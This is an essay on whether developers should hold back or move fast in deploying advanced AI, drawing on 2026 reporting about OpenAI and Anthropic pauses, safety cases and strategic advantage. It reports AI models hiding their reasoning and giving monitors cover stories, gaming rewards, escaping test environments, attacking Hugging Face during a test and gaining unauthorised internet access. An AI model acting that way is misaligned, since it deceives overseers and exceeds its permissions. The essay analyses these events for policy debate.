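# Caution or speed in deploying advanced AI under competition

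## The choice between holding back and moving first

The debate over caution and speed in deploying advanced AI is about what a company or government should do with a powerful system when nobody has yet shown that it is safe and others are close to building one like it. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether inside the company that built it, with selected customers, with the public or in armed forces. A caution-first policy, at one end of the debate, requires stated evidence of safety before an actor deploys a capability, so the burden of proof lies on those who want to deploy. A decisive-action policy, at the other end, calls for deploying the capability as soon as doing so gives the actor an important advantage, so those who want to wait have to make their case.

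A developer may believe that its newest system is months ahead of its rivals' but be unable to show that it is safe. If it holds back for more testing, a competitor that tests less may catch up, but if it deploys at once, it may cause an accident that testing would have prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this position in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use only. The sources are unnamed, so their view of the danger is hard to check,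 though an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had delayed training a recent model for security reasons.

### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, called this dilemma the AI deployment problem. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, and one that moves too slowly may let someone less careful cause one. He compared it to a race through a minefield, where every runner wants to be in front, but anyone who runs too fast can step on a mine, and a single mine is big enough to endanger them all. Every runner therefore has a stake in how the others run, unlike in an ordinary race, where a reckless runner who falls hurts only himself.

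The dilemma is much harder if the leader can't simply test whether a system is safe and act on the result, as Karnofsky assumes. Penalising dangerous behaviour in training may end that behaviour, or it may teach the system to behave dangerously only when nobody can stop it, and the two outcomes can look the same in tests. Making a system safe enough to sell may therefore take much less work, and a different kind of work, than making it safe against catastrophe. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

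In principle, a developer should deploy if the risk of not deploying is greater than the risk of deploying. To apply this rule, it needs to know how safe its own system is, how dangerous other developers' systems are, and how soon they will arrive, but it knows none of these well. Karnofsky adds that it will be easy for developers to lean towards concluding that their own systems are the safer ones. Two rivals can each conclude this, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

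Most of the minefield essay is about what a careful leader can do besides racing and waiting. It can put more work into alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its designers intend, for instance by building limited systems first and using them for safety research. It can look for evidence of danger and show it to competitors and others, since a competitor that sees a convincing demonstration may slow down on its own. (The evidence may also be reassuring, in which case the leader can go faster.) It can seek a deal with its competitors, anything from sharing safety research to a merger, within the limits of antitrust law. It can publish safety techniques while protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from thieves who would be less careful with them. Governments can watch for dangerous projects and stop them. Once a developer has good grounds for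 confidence in its system, Karnofsky wants it to move urgently to what he calls defensive deployment, because safe systems in wide use can find and patch security holes and make it harder for dangerous systems to gain money or allies.

This list offers only limited help to the developer in the opening case. Defensive deployment requires the evidence of safety that the developer lacks. Monitoring requires a government, and a deal requires a willing partner. That leaves alignment work, testing and security, which a single company can do on its own, but these all take time, and the developer was worried about losing time.

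Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between the two policies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it may leave it to authoritarian powers. It proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth or release of capability without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems, and that a careful company near the front can lead others to better practice, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts that careful work can make the risks very small, and that a company which races to set a good example induces others to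 race too. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Amodei's middle course looks sensible if good engineering is enough, but if it isn't, his approach adds another competitor to a dangerous race.

### Three dangers

The developer weighs the risks of harm from its own system, harm from a rival's system, and domination by a rival. Holding back reduces the first risk. Whether it increases the other two depends on who is behind, by how much, and how careful they are.

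Harm from one's own system can be an accident, such as a bad decision by software that runs a power grid. It can be misuse, when a person uses the system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Or it can be loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The remedies differ. Amodei ties misuse to the safeguards that developers put on a model, and loss of control to how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

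Most worries about losing control of AI start with misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This can happen without malice. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests, and a model can learn to get the reward by cheating. Such cheating is a nuisance in a weak system but much more serious in one that can get around its safety measures. Mills reports that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable.

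Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would make correction even harder because people could not follow what they were supervising. According to Mills, even the unreleased models of November 2026 had not reached that level. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes an essay by two heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who argue that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could end up beyond human control. If they are right, alignment and control are separate problems, and evidence that a system has the intended aims would not show that people could still correct it if those aims proved mistaken.

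A rival's system can fail in all the same ways as a developer's own, but the rival chooses the precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system falls on "winner and loser alike", so a developer that waits is still exposed. This is an argument for speed only if the rival is less careful than the developer and moving first would prevent the rival from deploying. If the rival deploys anyway, two risky systems are in use.

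Domination is different again because it can happen even when the rival's system works as intended. The rival uses the system to get its way. In the extreme case, it wins a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to prevail over everyone else and keep that position. Among states, the usual fear is that an authoritarian government will make its rule permanent.

Among companies, "domination" can mean something as ordinary as one firm taking most of a market. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to examine AI safety risks, includes a story about an executive at an invented firm, NovaMind, whose product would manage power grids and financial routing. A competitor is weeks away from releasing something similar. If both firms delay to finish their alignment work, they probably split the market. If only NovaMind delays, the competitor takes nearly all the business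 and the executive gets the blame. If only NovaMind rushes, it dominates the market and the executive gets a huge bonus. Waiting in this story puts money and careers at risk. That pressure is real, and one anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 specialists, expects competition to push firms to release models even when they understand internally that great harm is probable. But losing a market is much less serious than losing self-government, and people who argue for speed should say which is at stake.

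People who fear different dangers tend to want different policies. Karnofsky sorted them into two camps in 2021, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on his blog, Cold Takes. The "caution" frame is about how and when the world develops transformative AI, and the "competition" frame is about who gets it first. A later post sums up the caution frame as "will we screw things up and all lose?" Karnofsky expected people to overrate the competition frame by default, because beating a villain is more exciting than avoiding a shared accident, the work involved in competing is lucrative, and people are too sure about who the villains are. He still put serious weight on both frames, and he noted that someone mainly worried about accidents might want to move fast now to build a lead and use it to work on safety later.

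The matter is hard to settle by asking experts. The same Cold Takes essay cites a survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the probability that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. The survey is old and informal, but estimates that far apart could support almost any policy.

Fear of a rival can also reinforce itself. In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response, even if neither side has aggressive aims. Karnofsky imagines two companies that would both love to move slowly, but each speeds up because it suspects the other will not wait. The Cold Takes essay warns that countries suspecting each other of seeking permanent control might attack early to prevent it. With AI, speeding up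 to be safe from a rival also makes an accident more likely, and the accident can hurt both. Poor information makes these dangers worse. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

### Four decisions

In practice, the choice to deploy or wait consists of several separate decisions: whether to develop a capability, use it internally, release it, and field it in armed forces. The dangers differ from one decision to another.

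Developing an advanced AI system creates something that others can steal and that may misbehave during testing, but it also produces knowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes racing overall, describes the view that alignment research depends on having more capable systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. If that is true, it gives developers a reason to build and study a stronger system, but little reason to sell it.

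Keeping a model for internal use is often less cautious than it looks. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, but the model may still act against its developers' intentions. Unreleased models were behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company can also use the model to build its successor. The extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create more capable systems without human involvement. Secrecy also causes problems between competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. In this model, a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly.

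Releasing an AI system commercially attracts customers and revenue, but it also gives access to people who would misuse the system. Armed forces deciding whether to field one must also consider what an enemy might do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines the integration of AI into military command, logistics and intelligence. It suggests that persistent conflict makes delay more dangerous, so actors may field capable systems with less concern for their safety. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, which rests on the assumption that those in charge see misalignment as less serious than losing the conflict. That assumption seems plausible for a government at war and much less so for one at peace.

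In late 2026, Anthropic took a cautious approach to developing its next model while it continued to sell its current ones. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay did not affect the availability of existing models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research continued. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

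Amodei's proposals for legislation draw similar distinctions. They would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A law that covered only release would still let a company withhold a model from the public and use it at full speed for research into the next one.

### Why a few months matter

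A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, and the value of a lead of a given length depends on how fast capability grows. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. By September he was saying that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). None of these is a clean measurement of capability, and Amodei has products to sell, but they help explain why developers measure leads in weeks.

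Freedom Bunker, a partisan site and a weak source, also reports Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he called a six-week delay "very substantial". If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a rule Anthropic has adopted that bars it from using a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models' capabilities for 14 days after training. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait would restrict only that kind of research and exempt safety work, so a company would lose less than a day of progress for each day it waited. Even so, 90 days is about the length of a three-month lead, and a company that adopted the longer wait alone would run a considerable risk of its rivals catching up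 in that time.

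## What a caution-first policy requires

A developer that gives up part of its lead by waiting should be able to say what it is waiting for. "We will deploy when it is safe" is hardly a policy, because nobody can check it and the developer can redefine "safe". A workable caution-first policy needs a trigger that starts the restriction, a standard of evidence for lifting it, someone to judge whether the evidence meets that standard, and a rule for resuming.

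One monitoring rule shows most of these parts on a small scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models in training and testing. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. OpenAI does not state what would let the activity start again.

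Stricter rules can begin after an incident or when a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of the highest level in cybersecurity, "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

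A capability trigger can start a restriction before anyone is hurt, but the developer has to know what level of capability is dangerous, and early thresholds were partly guesswork. An incident trigger requires no such forecast, but it starts a restriction only after something has gone wrong, so the damage from that first incident has to be small enough to survive.

AI developers have borrowed a standard of evidence from other safety-critical industries, the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. It doubts that anyone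 can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

A caution-first policy differs from a ban because evidence can lift it, though if nobody can meet the standard, it has the same effect as a ban. It also differs from a pause with a fixed end, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a frontier model, which ends regardless of what the company has learned. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes halting AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Development could therefore restart because of China's behaviour, even if nobody had shown that the systems were safe.

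Staged release means giving a system to a small group first and widening access later. It fits a caution-first policy if the developer bases each decision to widen access on what it learned from the previous group, rather than on a marketing schedule.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on deployment is that some mistakes cannot be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the logic in 1974 for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. Someone who leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but building is irreversible. If next year will bring better information, leaving the land alone has a value beyond what the land itself provides, because it keeps both choices open. Economists call this extra benefit option value.

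The same reasoning applies to a powerful AI system. Suppose the system brings a benefit B if it is safe and an irreversible loss L if it is dangerous, and the developer estimates the probability of danger as p. The expected value of deploying now is (1 − p)B − pL. The developer can instead accept a delay that reduces the expected value by c, during which tests detect a dangerous system with probability d. Assume for simplicity that the tests never flag a safe system as dangerous. If the developer deploys only when the tests find nothing, the expected value is (1 − p)B − p(1 − d)L − c. The gain from waiting is the difference, pdL − c.

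In one example, a safe system brings a benefit of 100, a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000, the chance of danger is 5%, and delaying deployment to run tests loses 10. If the tests are perfect, waiting gains 40 on average. If they catch only one dangerous system in five, waiting gains nothing on average. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system and repair the damage for 100, it should deploy at once, because even perfect tests would prevent an average loss of only 5, less than the 10 lost through delay.

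These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on the quality of the tests. If nobody learns anything during a delay, d is zero and the delay has drawbacks but no benefit. This is a serious problem for AI because, as Karnofsky worries, systems may behave well only when they are being tested. A developer that wants to justify a delay should therefore say what work it will do in that time and why the work is likely to reveal a hidden fault.

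Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, a faster schedule would have saved some of the people who die during any pause.

### Strong and weak precaution

A similar idea in law and regulation is called the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing but leaves people free to weigh costs. The strong form forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents show that it is safe.

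The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action, because both carry risks. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but harms the patients it would have cured. If both outcomes are serious and neither is certain, the principle prohibits both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they notice some risks and overlook others. A government that feared a rival's AI project could cite precaution as a reason to attack it.

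The objection applies well to AI in cybersecurity. During testing, OpenAI's model Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws in real software, and the company began reporting them to the software's maintainers. In later security tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Withholding the model from everybody would keep it from attackers who could exploit such flaws, but also from defenders who could repair them, leaving the flaws in place for someone else to find.

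Sunstein accepts some precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he agrees with the option-value argument that it can be worth giving something up to keep options open when a harm might be irreversible. Although a general demand that AI be proved safe cannot meet his objection, a caution-first policy can if it names the harm it is meant to prevent and accounts for the downsides of waiting.

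### OpenAI's pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI restricted its own work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which a limited number of staff were using internally. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment over long tasks.

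A much more serious incident occurred the same month, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon opened a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring.

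On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. "Cannot rule out" is a demanding capability trigger because the developer has to act before it is sure. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold until 1 September, so a rule that required proof would have taken effect more than three weeks later.

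These restrictions ended at different times. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

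OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and it acknowledges that caution has come at great cost and delay to its frontier research.

OpenAI released Astra, sold as GPT-6 Astra, in stages. It judged its safeguards good enough for release but planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers at first, and to extend them later through a programme for defenders. Other users would get a version with tighter limits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

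OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a simulation, based on the Hugging Face incident, that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are good evidence that Astra would not repeat a known failure, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also designed, ran and judged the tests itself.

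In another incident in September, only weeks after OpenAI had tightened its network controls, a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, work resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. Before resuming, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported no easy way that agents could have reached the internet while evading its monitors.

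METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes as of 22 October.

Late in September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explained that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision fits OpenAI's general commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It is OpenAI's clearest example of a caution-first policy that year, since the model failed a test and the company did not release it. Weeks earlier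 OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, so good results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

### Anthropic's delays

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model earlier in the year, from February to June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

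Anthropic's models also had incidents during testing over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models at both Anthropic and Meta had got out of their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

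In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that these models required a higher standard of both than Anthropic had at the time. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the decision. Diario TI adds that the delay could grow longer, that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic describes its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

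Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The claim of a delay does have some independent support. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, treated the delay as news on 30 November, but Tech Trenches found it in a prospectus that Anthropic had filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that the company moved something.

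OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses share a weakness, because the company that would gain from resuming also decides whether it may. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, could check the evidence, but they would need the power to delay a restart before the decision was theirs. Under Amodei's legislative proposals, a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds above which a model needs matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI, he has not proposed values for these thresholds.

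### Learning by releasing early

Some people object that developers learn safety by releasing things early and fixing what goes wrong. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, observes that rapid iteration features in leading AI companies' stated approaches to risk. His own proposal concerns the rules more than the systems. He wants companies to publish rough risk-management practices early, try them out and keep revising them. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

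His reason is that rigorous standards could take decades. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core, whereas the possible harms from AI are broader and vaguer. To judge whether a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer would need to know which steps the model could assist with, for which people and which weapons, and it would have no past cases to count. A company that refused to deploy anything until it had such answers would in effect have adopted a ban on deployment.

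Some evidence also supports the bolder claim that developers need to release the systems themselves. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would not be known in time for a useful prediction. OpenAI's long-running model also failed in ways that its tests had missed.

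But OpenAI learned about those failures from limited internal use, and it could switch off access when they appeared. The episode is much stronger evidence for small, reversible trials than for general release. Learning from mistakes also requires someone to notice them and be able to correct them, and both conditions fail in the worst cases of misuse and loss of control. Karnofsky himself warns that solid answers about weapons may not come until systems that clearly pose the risk exist, and by then the danger may already be significant.

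His narrower proposal is compatible with a caution-first policy, as long as a company sets its standard before seeing the test results and publishes any later change. Otherwise, a company under pressure can lower the standard and claim that the change reflects what it has learned. Anthropic loosened its promise in February 2026, when it made a pause depend partly on its lead over competitors.

### Resilience or restriction

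Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, broadly the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology and safety concerns already slow the use of AI where errors have serious consequences. For example, new curbs such as circuit breakers followed the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading was suspected of playing a part. They argue that drastic restrictions based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

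Slow adoption by customers does not protect against a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test, and by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These events count against one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, their view that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development.

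OpenAI's remedies for these incidents were mostly resilience measures, including stronger isolation, faster alarms and repaired software. They took weeks of engineering, and pausing provided some of that time. A developer can therefore restrict a model for a while and use that time to build resilience against it.

People still disagree about irreversible harms. If people permanently lose control of AI, they also lose the ability to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Those who agree have little reason to accept long delays, but anyone who puts the chance of permanent loss of control at even a few per cent will want to restrict the systems most likely to cause it, as well as build resilience.

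### Safeguards that postpone failure

Safeguards may also make matters worse by postponing a failure until systems are more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. Chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to let her fall from higher up.

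The argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. Second, the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Third, safeguards increase how powerful AI is expected to be at that point. Fourth, nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. The conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a philosophical puzzle, a seemingly sound argument for a conclusion that is very hard to believe, though they find the argument disturbingly robust.

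Critics can attack different premises. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. People who favour mitigation accept that a failure will come but think they can limit the damage. Others point to what people might learn from the first failure, or to the good that AI does before it happens.

Cappelen and colleagues answer the optimists with three arguments about AI safety. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety becomes increasingly hard to achieve, while causing harm takes no precision. And even if AI strengthens safety and danger equally, chance fluctuations will sometimes let danger outstrip safety.

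Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% risk of disaster each year adds up to about 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The case for certain failure therefore depends on the claim that reliability has a ceiling. If it does, the yearly risk cannot keep falling towards zero, and disaster comes eventually unless people stop building more powerful systems or find another way to escape the risk.

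The argument applies more to some parts of a caution-first policy than to others. A pause that stops capability from growing does not make a later failure more dangerous, but safeguards that let a company resume training might. OpenAI restarted its largest run because it had stronger controls, and if those controls have a hidden weakness, it may not show until the model is more powerful. A rule for resuming should therefore require stronger evidence for stronger systems, including evidence that the developer can contain a failure it did not prevent.

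Leaving present AI systems unsafe in the hope that an early disaster will prompt caution is a poor policy. It would mean accepting deaths that safeguards could have prevented, and it would work only if the disaster made people stop or become much more careful. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to tighten its controls, but a competitor that had suffered no such failure could keep building more powerful systems.

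## The argument for decisive action

The competitor that keeps building while others tighten their controls is the main reason people give for moving fast. Supporters of a decisive-action policy rarely write out their whole argument, but it needs five premises:

1. A small lead in AI can quickly grow into a large one.
2. A large lead can become a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A rival would use that advantage worse.
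4. Moving fast removes more danger than it adds.
5. Moving fast does not itself create the race.

Anyone who accepts all five should want the better side to build and deploy as fast as it can. This conclusion has had some influence in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

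### How a small lead could grow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the speed of AI progress as the effort put into improving a system divided by how hard it is to improve further. Human researchers supply the effort at first. Once AI does most of the work, each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Bostrom expected that if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days, one project would almost certainly have a clear lead, because rivals are rarely only days apart. If the change took decades, several projects would probably reach superintelligence at about the same time.

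If progress accelerates, a lead can stay the same length in time while becoming far more important. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader stays about 19% ahead. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the leader is also about 19% ahead after a year, but it is twice as capable as the follower after 21 months and nearly five times as capable after a little over 23. These numbers are invented, and no real process could keep to the second schedule, which would imply infinite capability at 24 months.

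*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also discusses several ways for followers to catch up that the example leaves out. Copying the frontier may be easier than advancing it, and a follower can train its own model on a better model's answers or steal the better model. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers. If a leader hurries and neglects security, its rival may therefore end up with the same model.

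The leading American companies have so far stayed within a few months of one another, which suggests that followers are catching up about as fast as leaders pull away. That could change as AI does more of the research. The premise would be well supported if one developer's lead kept growing because AI was doing more of its research, and if nobody could steal or copy its model.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

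Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. This definition is hard to test. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale defines the advantage more narrowly as a state's ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could provide such an advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared the advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had better technology and crushed a large Iraqi army while losing few soldiers. He argued that if superintelligence packs decades of military progress into a few years, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. Unlike Iraq, however, China and Russia have nuclear weapons.

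The political scientist James Fearon explains that to overcome that difference, a state would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. His analysis appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by the research organisation RAND.

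The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together, and nobody could rehearse the attack on the real target. A plan that depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would have no real tests to learn from.

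Fearon thinks a perfect missile shield faces even greater obstacles, since an enemy can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if the shield worked, the enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or hide them there in advance. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

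Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them for the 80,000 Hours podcast, they think a cyberattack is perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A command bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles, but the networks that connect it to the weapons are more exposed. Fearon answers that states can isolate those networks much more rigorously. An attack on them would also disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the arsenal or overthrow the government before the enemy recovered.

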